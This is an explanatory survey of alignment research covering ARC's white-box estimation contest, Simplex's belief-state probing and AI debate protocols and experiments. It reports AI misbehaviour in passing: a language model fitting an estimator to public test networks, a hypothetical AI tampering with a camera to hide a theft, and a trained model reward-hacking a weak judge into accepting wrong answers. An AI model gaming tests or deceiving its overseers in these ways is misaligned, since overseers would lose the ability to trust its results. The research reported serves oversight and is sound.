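| Phase 1, June 18 to July 31 | 256 wide, 32 layers | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2, closes October 17 | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 | Still open |

In every round the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the fourfold increase in depth, which made the task harder for ARC's known methods. The best Phase 1 entries tended to use sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), although ARC had strongly expected when it launched the contest that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower so that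 cumulant methods would be more competitive. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries at that point, and as of early October neither phase has official winners.

The Phase 1 result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is about the best algorithm that exists and the contestants had six weeks to find one. ARC also proved an advantage only for networks that are wide enough for their depth. But the result shows that the choice of task matters a great deal. At 32 layers, the scoring favored work that is less useful to ARC, and people who knew the theory had to spot this and change the network.

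*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a Phase 1 write-up, shows how this went for one contestant. The contestant began with an analytic method that tracks means and covariances, and tried three times to improve one part of it without success. The method's mean squared error was 8.37 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling with 5,000 inputs. The contestant switched to sampling, paired each input with its negative, and adjusted the inputs so that their mean and covariance were exactly right. The final score was 23 times better than the first. The write-up credits Claude, Anthropic's language model, with the code, experiments and text.

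Another contestant, who left almost all of the research to language models, published a list of 69 failed ideas and had also caught one model fitting the estimator to the public test networks. A clear score evidently attracts a lot of low-effort work, including work by language models and people with no stake in the theory, and someone still has to sort through it.

ARC planned for this with a second type of prize, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the entry that most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave the choice to ARC's discretion and state that ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code. The judges will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, so the scores save them reading time, but they still have to decide which idea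 matters.

### What a good score leaves open

ARC starts by trying to understand the average output of a random network, although nobody needs to know that for its own sake. It argues that a trained network still contains all the mess of a random one, with learned structure on top. Christiano says that interpretability researchers who begin with trained networks often explain part of a behavior and then reach a point where a lot of messy and complicated things happen. They can't tell whether the important part is hidden in the mess. If they fully understood the random case, they could follow each new piece of structure as training added it. Christiano also wants to find out early if the random case is impossible, so that ARC can give up.

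Several contestants asked for trained networks instead. Hilton's team replied that a fair contest would be harder to design. Once the organizers settle on a training procedure, contestants can train thousands of their own networks and fit a program that guesses the answer from the weights. Such a program could win without containing any explanation. The score works best on the problem furthest from practical use, and ARC has yet to find an equally good score for the problem it cares about.

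Winer calls the search for estimators for new architectures "extremely parallelizable". One academic outside ARC could extend the MLP work to transformers, another could work on Turing machines, and a third could study a system from condensed-matter physics. ARC's researchers still learn something from each new case.

The rest is less ready for newcomers. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding learned structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". He sees handling real-world data as a series of bounded technical questions that currently need too much background to hand to outsiders. Someone must also define what counts as a catastrophe or as good behavior, which he considers the most neglected part. Few people have the strong grasp of both ARC's methods and alignment in general that this requires.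 Mechanistic anomaly detection, an optional part, would flag a good-looking output that the model had produced for the wrong reasons. Winer doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work.

A few dozen mathematicians and physicists could therefore find work on estimators now. But if nobody solves the problem of learned structure, their later results will add little, just as toy models add little when their findings don't transfer.

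### Matolcsi's obstacles and the 2026 reply

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of the agenda and, with ARC's support, published a detailed account of its obstacles. His greatest worry was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and researchers have to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But if they can accept brute facts, they could also accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to", which is the claim they need to examine.

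At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by having a search program with a limited budget explain the most important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could specify what was important. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned about gravity. A program rewarded for good explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which plays no part in the model's behavior, and never reach the part that matters for safety.

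Explanations that refer to goals also worried him. If an AI is guarding a diamond and a camera pointed at it shows a diamond, you could explain the picture by saying that the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond. The same explanation would hold if the AI had let a thief take the diamond and tampered with the camera.

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC had changed its position and no longer accepted brute facts about anything purely computational. In 2025 it would have accepted as a brute fact, in explaining a chess program, that a queen is worth nine pawns. Now an estimator has to derive how much losing a queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than someone could by playing out a batch of games. Only facts about data from the outside world can stay unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest set of facts that is sufficient. This allows a simple fact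 such as "Obama follows Barack" but excludes "the model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

The budget problem also changes. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network, and leaves unstructured details to the estimator, which can work them out with more compute.

This addresses where to draw the line, but it requires a much stronger claim. If ARC fails to explain a network that does pure computation, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the behavior a brute fact. Christiano accepts that this makes the agenda look more ambitious. He also concedes that separating what a network has learned about the world from its internal machinery still takes substantial work, which ARC has mostly put off. He offers no guarantee that an AI built by another AI will be safe. The AlgZoo networks are a fair test of the new position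 because their tasks involve no data from the outside world, and ARC has not yet passed that test.

### Hiring, and Christiano's return

ARC paused a hiring round for theorists in January 2024 and paused hiring again in April 2025. A job posting from the second pause described a team of four permanent members and between zero and three temporary ones (ARC, 2025). ARC offered most people $150,000 to $400,000 a year, well above Timaeus's salaries, so a lack of money for salaries probably didn't keep the team small.

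Matolcsi's experience suggests another reason. Soon after he joined, he volunteered to write public explanations of ARC's plans. He kept putting it off because he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. After fifteen months he still didn't fully understand their thinking. If a full-time theorist with daily access to the founders can't learn the agenda in that time, hardly anyone can become a lead researcher quickly. This is only one person's experience, though, and Christiano says the plans were more ambiguous in 2025 than they are now.

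The matching sampling principle seems to have made it easier to start. The physicist in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had never been very familiar with ARC's agenda, yet within a two-week visit he was working on small problems that suited his background in statistical physics. People who want a permanent job normally visit for about ten weeks first, and ARC expected to make offers to between a third and a half of its visiting researchers. If each of four permanent researchers supervised one visitor at a time, all year round, ARC could try out about twenty people a year and make offers to seven to ten, enough to roughly triple the team if all accepted. Supervision at that rate would constantly take up the permanent staff's time, but it wouldn't rule out fast growth.

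Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects the organization to grow rapidly over the following months, but his first two openings are for a chief of staff and an automation lead. The chief of staff will run hiring and operations and take over fundraising, communication and project management that would otherwise fall to Christiano. The automation lead will build tools so that language models can do more of ARC's technical work. A hiring round for researchers will follow within a few months. This order makes sense if Christiano's time is ARC's scarcest resource, since both hires would free some of it before new researchers need it.

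He presents ARC's approach as a backup in case existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he considers 20 to 30% likely. The approach depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a network computes has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained models, including models trained on real-world data. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

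A director trying to recruit has little reason to publish odds that low, so they are more believable than a confident forecast would be. The odds also affect how many people ARC should hire, and when. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A theorist who took as long as Matolcsi to learn the agenda might still be learning it when ARC gave it up, while someone who can build an estimator for a new architecture in ten weeks could contribute well before then.

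## Computational mechanics at Simplex and the step from toy models to language models

ARC's researchers want to explain everything a network computes, and they have yet to manage it for a trained network with 432 parameters. Simplex, a research organization that the physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai founded in 2024, has a narrower aim. Its researchers work out what a network must keep track of to predict its training data well, then look for that in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. This has worked very well on toy models, and in 2026 several people tried it on language models, so there is now some direct evidence about whether it transfers to them.

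The theory comes from computational mechanics, which *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes as a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose a machine has two internal states, A and B, and prints a star or a dot at each step. You can see what it prints but not which state it is in. It prints a star with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. This is a hidden Markov model.

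You start with a belief of 0.5 that the machine is in state A, and it prints a star. The chance that it was in A and printed a star was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it was in B and printed a star was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so your belief that it was in A rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. The machine may have switched states since then, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1, or about 0.75. If it prints a dot next, the same two steps lower your belief in A to 0.32.

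One formula covers both steps:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of current beliefs, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each current state and next state, the probability of printing symbol x and making that move. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of the top line, and dividing by that total makes the new beliefs sum to 1. For the star, the top line is (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by the total of 0.55 gives about 0.75 and 0.25.

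A network that learns to predict the machine's output is never given the letters A and B. Simplex claims that the network's activations will still come to contain these probabilities, because it needs them to predict as well as possible. "Belief" here means only this list of probabilities.

A network may need to track more than the odds for the next symbol to predict later symbols well. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit forever. If you start watching at an unknown point, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If you have just seen 1 and then 0, the odds are still even, but the next two symbols can't both be 0, whereas at the start the chance of that was one in six. A predictor that treated the two situations alike would do worse on the symbol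 after next.

### The 2024 experiment

The main test used an artificial process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints A, B or C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state prints its most likely letter about 77% of the time. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with about 140,000 parameters to predict the next letter from up to ten letters of context. Because they had specified the process, they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after each of the 88,572 possible sequences of up to ten letters.

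A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so you can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Mathematicians call such a triangle, and its counterparts in other dimensions, a simplex. For Mess3, the correct beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

For every sequence, the team recorded the 64 activations at the end of the network's last layer. They then fitted a linear probe, which uses linear regression to find the weighted sums of those 64 numbers that come closest to the three correct probabilities. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by roughly 0.02.

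A probe that combines 64 numbers might produce a fractal from anything, so the team fitted it on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, where the error was similar. They also shuffled the correct beliefs among the sequences, and the probe then put every point near the center of the triangle.

A second process generates two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit odds. The team had to combine the activations of all the layers to find the beliefs, because no single layer contained them.

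At a hackathon that Simplex helped to run in June 2024, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the same task perfectly, but with no linear representation of the beliefs. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the beliefs, and the probing experiment was needed to show that training produces networks where it does. That experiment didn't show that the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

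### Making room for more complicated worlds

Shai and colleagues pointed out that this work would be hard to extend to natural language, or even a realistic board game, because a full belief would have more dimensions than the network has activations. A large network could only represent a compressed version, and in 2024 nobody knew what that would look like.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) offered one possible answer in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five processes at once, each with three hidden dimensions, and combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols. Nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes. A joint belief about every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks ended up using about ten, even when they had room for all 242. With 20 such processes, a joint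 belief would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, and separate beliefs would need 40.

The team then linked the processes so that keeping a separate belief about each one lost some information. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. These data were artificial too, but if natural text also has nearly independent parts, a language model could represent useful beliefs about it in the dimensions it has.

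In other follow-up work, Simplex (2025) reported that networks trained on tosses from 29 differently biased coins got temporarily worse at predicting a fair coin as they saw more tosses, as the theory had implied, because chance streaks first pointed to a biased coin. Simplex also found processes for which an ordinary list of probabilities would have to be infinitely long. Networks trained on these processes represented beliefs in a compact form that uses mathematics from quantum mechanics, and these beliefs don't have to lie in a triangle.

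### Three tests closer to natural language

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters (F, Q and sometimes V) generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that point, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

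The team also altered the activations to represent a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this changed the model's prediction to fit the new belief, often about as accurately as its normal predictions fit the true belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This goes beyond the 2024 result because it suggests that the model's predictions depend on the representation.

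The R² values overstate the evidence. In three of the four families of process, probes also scored surprisingly well on letters with no hidden structure. The margin over that baseline varied across processes roughly as the theory implies, but the team had picked processes that the models could predict well, and the margin disappeared for some of the others they tried. For the model they studied most closely, a rule using only the last three to five letters typically predicted as well as the model did, although the activations contained enough information to do better.

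Reading 20,000 random letters is also very different from what a language model usually does. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports related structures in models that read sequences of numbers, and it too describes the extension to natural language as an open problem.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer by hiding a process in prose. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking passages, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter network from scratch on 400,000 of these passages.

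The best probe had an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the model that wrote the text, and 12.5% for guessing. A control network trained on text that jumped between the same eight directions at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same passages. Most of the 0.49 therefore seems to come from recognizing each direction by its effect on the text, and only a little from knowing the order of the ring.

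In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief geometries in a 9-billion-parameter model as it processed ordinary web text, without planting any beforehand. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder to break one layer's activity into 16,384 features, then grouped those that pointed in similar directions. In 13 groups, the activity roughly filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. In five of the 13, the position inside the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, as you would expect if the position represented a belief. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test, but three is a small sample. If five passes were assigned at random among all 16 groups, there would be a 29% chance that none went to those three.

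Levinson calls the findings preliminary. One of the most successful groups has no clear interpretation, because language models couldn't reliably describe its corners. Another seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person. When Levinson pushed the model toward one of this group's corners, the continuation matched that corner's description 42% of the time, but the match rate for random groups was as high as 36%. The group's advantage over single features also disappeared in the middle of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most.

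### Why a result can get lost on the way

With Mess3, researchers knew the correct belief for every sequence, so a poor fit would have counted against the theory. Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, so if a probe for grammatical person fits badly, the theory may be wrong or the model may track a slightly different distinction. Levinson may also have looked for the wrong shape, since Simplex's work suggests that some beliefs don't form triangles. A good fit is almost as ambiguous, because a probe can find a variable that only correlates with the one the model uses.

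The theory makes a testable claim about English only when somebody specifies the states of the hidden Markov model that is supposed to generate it. No experiment could contradict the claim that some hidden Markov model generates English, because that is true of any collection of token sequences if you allow infinitely many states.

Singular learning theory and ARC's estimators have the same shortage of known answers, but toy-model findings also fail to transfer for other reasons. Researchers choose a toy task partly because it makes the effect they want to study easy to see, as the selection of the 40 processes shows. A toy network also has a single task and usually plenty of capacity, so it has room to learn a clean solution. A language model uses the same activations for a huge number of tasks, and a rough approximation may be enough for any one of them.

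A finding can therefore still hold in a larger model but explain very little of what that model does. Jerpelea's network arranged the eight states in the order of the ring, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. But the ring accounted for only 38% of the differences between the states, even though the process that produced it was present in every passage the network was trained on.

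People can mean several things by transfer, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| What would count as transfer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A language model tracks a known hidden process in its prompt | Shown in open models with up to 9 billion parameters, for selected processes |
| Changing the belief changes the model's predictions to match | Shown for the same kind of prompt, but only for the next symbol |
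| A network trained on natural-looking text tracks a known variable hidden in it | Partly shown in one network with 110 million parameters |
| A language model holds beliefs about a variable in ordinary text that researchers specified beforehand | Not shown; Levinson's search found five candidates |
| The same is true in a frontier model, for a variable that matters for safety | Not shown |

Simplex has suggested a variable that might belong in the last row, which is a model's beliefs about which of many personas it should continue a text as. A model may encode such beliefs because continuing a text requires inferring what kind of person is writing it. Researchers who could read those beliefs might notice a model shifting toward a harmful persona before it did anything harmful.

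### What the toy models were good for

Toy experiments can settle whether an effect exists. If the fractal had not appeared in a small network with nothing else to learn, researchers would have had little reason to look for belief states in a model with 9 billion parameters. Because it did appear, Balcells and colleagues knew what to look for, and they used essentially the same formula and kind of probe as the 2024 team.

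Toy models are also useful for testing new methods. Before searching a language model, Levinson tried the search on a small network trained on five known processes. The search found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. Without that check, the 13 groups would be much less credible.

Toy models also take almost no time or compute to train. On Simplex's home page, a 42-parameter network trains in the visitor's browser, and the fractal forms as they watch. Testing a wrong idea at this scale wastes an afternoon, but in a large model it could waste months and a lot of compute, and perhaps no one could tell that the idea was wrong.

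But the 2024 experiment already showed that networks can represent beliefs about hidden states, so testing another artificial process of the same kind would add very little.

### Work for more people, and work that needs an idea

The February 2026 paper on separate beliefs lists nine authors, seven of them affiliated with Simplex. Xavier Poncini, a Simplex researcher who worked on the September paper, brings the count to at least eight if nobody left between the two papers. Simplex said in July 2025 that it was expanding its team with money from the Astera Institute, a science funder. Astera's *AI Safety* page describes Simplex as its largest effort in that field and says Simplex is now extending its approach to frontier systems. The September paper also had support from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute.

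In 2026 Simplex advertised for research scientists in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and for senior research scientists in the Bay Area. In its *Research Scientist* advertisement, it asks for people who can do rigorous mathematics and also work with real models and data. In another copy, it asks for depth in at least one quantitative field, such as physics or neuroscience, and far more people have that depth than know computational mechanics.

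Outsiders have already done a good deal of the experimental work. The September paper had three joint first authors, none of whom were at Simplex. Levinson is an independent researcher who received a scholarship and compute from Simplex, and Jerpelea wrote the Columbia University paper alone. At the 2024 hackathon, Keenan Pepper showed that recurrent networks, an older design, represent beliefs too. They got useful results from a theory that physicists had published long before Simplex existed, so the need for tacit understanding seems to be a much weaker limit here than at ARC.

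More staff could test more processes and models, measure whether beliefs get sharper as models grow, and insert several variables into the same text. Levinson thinks the next step is to build collections of ordinary text in which people can reliably label the hidden state. Much of that work takes patience, and a larger team could share it once someone has decided which states are worth labeling.

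The harder problem is to find belief states in a language model without knowing in advance what they are about, and then confirm that they are real. Simplex calls this belief discovery at scale and treats it as a near-term goal. Levinson's search is one attempt, and its main weakness was that nobody could check the result. Ten more people could run the same search on ten more models and still be unable to check what they found. Someone also has to extend the theory to networks that predict imperfectly, as every language model does.

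Supervision takes time even when the theory is easy to learn. The September paper had three authors from Simplex and three from outside, and at that ratio eight researchers could take on eight more. MATS, a fellowship program in which the two founders supervise research, asks on its *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* page for "relatively autonomous" people to lead a project of their choice, so the ratio could improve with the right fellows. A reliable way to confirm beliefs in ordinary text would make a much bigger difference. Every variable in every large model would then be a possible project, and most wouldn't need a founder to judge whether they had worked.

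## Debate between AI systems: a theory whose experiments are easier to hand out

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. A judge who is less capable than either of them, usually a person or a weaker model, decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Simplex's researchers often can't tell whether an experiment on a language model has worked, but debate researchers usually can, because they ask questions with known answers and count how often the judge gets them right.

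Debate is meant to provide scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based the idea on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, you ask where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. You only have to judge the point where the argument stops, rather than compare every destination yourself.

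### The 2018 theorem

Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 100 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and whether the last number is prime.

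Irving and colleagues proved a general result by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If someone else supplies an answer with evidence, it can settle the problems in NP. Each further turn of debate extends the range, and with a polynomial number of turns, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

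"Optimal play" is a very strong assumption, since it requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. The theorem also does not establish that any training process would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, and they treat the claim about lying as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

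### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob can only choose the right half if he can count the primes himself. With limited computing power, he can get stuck even on an easy question. Suppose a quick test has shown that a 600-digit number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Alice falsely claims that it is prime and offers two sub-claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none between X and the number itself. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he would have to find a factor to tell which, and that could take longer than the age of the universe.

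Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the obstacles that experiments with human debaters revealed. Ignoring any argument said to contain a flaw that nobody can locate doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest Bob could then claim that every correct argument has a hidden flaw.

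*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can go through all of them, and the judge looks only at the step he disputes. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that humans can check may be far too long to write out, even when an AI could check a short version.

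*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking claims into sub-claims. In its protocol, Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. In the factoring example, Bob could give each sub-claim a 50% chance. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can't show that he is wrong, and on average she gains nothing by lying.

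An honest Alice can lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities of her sub-claims would overturn the conclusion. She needs a stable argument, one with enough separate evidence that small errors don't change the conclusion. If she can't find one, the protocol rejects her claim even though it is true. This makes debate less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could make a false claim look true,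 and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

With three levels of claims like the first one, there are 99³ (about 970,000) claims at the bottom. If Alice is lying, a random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a lie, so three hundred runs, with one human judgment each, would catch her more than 99% of the time. Honesty is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

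Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers to its queries. All earlier theory of debate made that assumption.

Outsiders have been able to contribute to the theory itself fairly easily. The main theorem on prover-estimator debate originally contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, computer scientists at two American universities, found and fixed it, joined the corrected paper as co-authors in July 2026, and then worked out the new protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. Much of what they needed to know is standard complexity theory, which universities teach. Other parts of the theory overlap with questions that complexity theorists already study. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for instance, connects the number of bits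 of a debate that a judge must read to a central open problem in the field. Debate seems to depend much less on tacit understanding than ARC's plans, which took a full-time theorist more than fifteen months to understand.

### What happened with real judges

In the 2018 experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. They argued by revealing pixels one at a time to a judge, which was a small neural network. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

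Results with text were less consistent. In experiments up to 2024, debate usually helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't reliably beat asking the judge directly. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is easier than exposing a bad argument.

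The newer experiments mostly avoid hidden texts. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of them started with a wrong belief about the general topic. Other judges were given consultancy instead, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong.

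*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper's score gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones.

The first four rows of the table come from Carro and colleagues' experiments and the last two from Elasky and colleagues'.

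| Judge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Before and after debate | 41.3% to 57.6% correct |
| People | Before and after consultancy | 51.3% to 48.8% correct |
| GPT-5.2 | Before and after debate | 84.9% to 90.4% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Before and after debate | 85.3% to 79.0% correct, possibly by chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate against consultancy | 7 to 16 points better with debate |
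| gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-4B | Debate against consultancy | No significant difference |

The improvement for human judges is real but modest. Guessing would give 50%, and more than two in five judges were still wrong afterwards. When the final question was about a related point the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Pooling several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked better and reached 65.3%.

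Consultancy can be too weak a baseline for debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which a stronger consultant made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with it more often. Elasky and colleagues used a fairer version in which the consultant defends its own answer. They found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. They tested only five pairs of models and present this conclusion as a hypothesis.

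Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues looked for ways to mislead people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They generated debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The team kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so the average unfiltered rewrite might have less effect.

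All of these debaters were prompted rather than trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems and earned a reward when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside it raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy mostly held after the peak. Training on the correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

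In preliminary runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The team fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words. Before that limit, it was evidently easier in that setting to lie than to refute a lie.

### Why so many people can run these experiments

An experiment on debate needs questions with known answers, a judge and a count of correct verdicts. A team can start a new project by changing any one of these, without having to follow a proof about PSPACE. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, Liu and colleagues used detective stories, and a third team could use tax law.

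The three 2026 experiments that used prompted debaters have 25 authors, who work at a small research company and at universities in Argentina, Italy, the United States and elsewhere. None of them is an author of the 2018 theorem or of the protocols that followed it. The experiments are also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid each of their 400 participants $4.50 plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, or at most $2,000 in total before the recruiting platform's fees. But few outsiders could repeat the training experiment at that scale, because it used Google's own models and a proprietary training algorithm.

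Debate therefore has more room for newcomers than any of the three agendas in the preceding sections. The UK AI Security Institute, where much of the recent theory was developed, encourages newcomers by dividing its wider list of problems into questions for separate disciplines. Its *Our priority research areas* arranges these roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

### Whether judge accuracy bears on the theory

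Under the 2018 theorem, the right answer wins if the debaters play optimally and the judge makes no mistakes. An experiment in which 57.6% of judges choose correctly after reading a debate between two prompted models doesn't meet these conditions, so its result can neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. A figure of 95% wouldn't confirm it either, because debates between imperfect debaters don't show which answer would win under optimal play.

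The newer protocols are even further from the experiments. None of the four experiments from 2026 has an estimator who assigns probabilities to sub-claims, or a debater who can object that an argument is too sensitive. An obfuscated argument also has to be long enough to conceal a flaw, and Carro and colleagues' debaters had only 300 words each. Elasky and colleagues state that they test a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers.

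In theory, extra turns extend the problems a judge can decide from NP to PSPACE. Yet when Elasky and colleagues removed every turn after the critic's opening statement, the judges did just as well. Perhaps these tasks don't need long arguments, or today's models can't make good use of them. In the training experiment, however, an extra turn did make up for a weaker judge. Neither experiment could distinguish a weakness in the theory from a weakness in the models.

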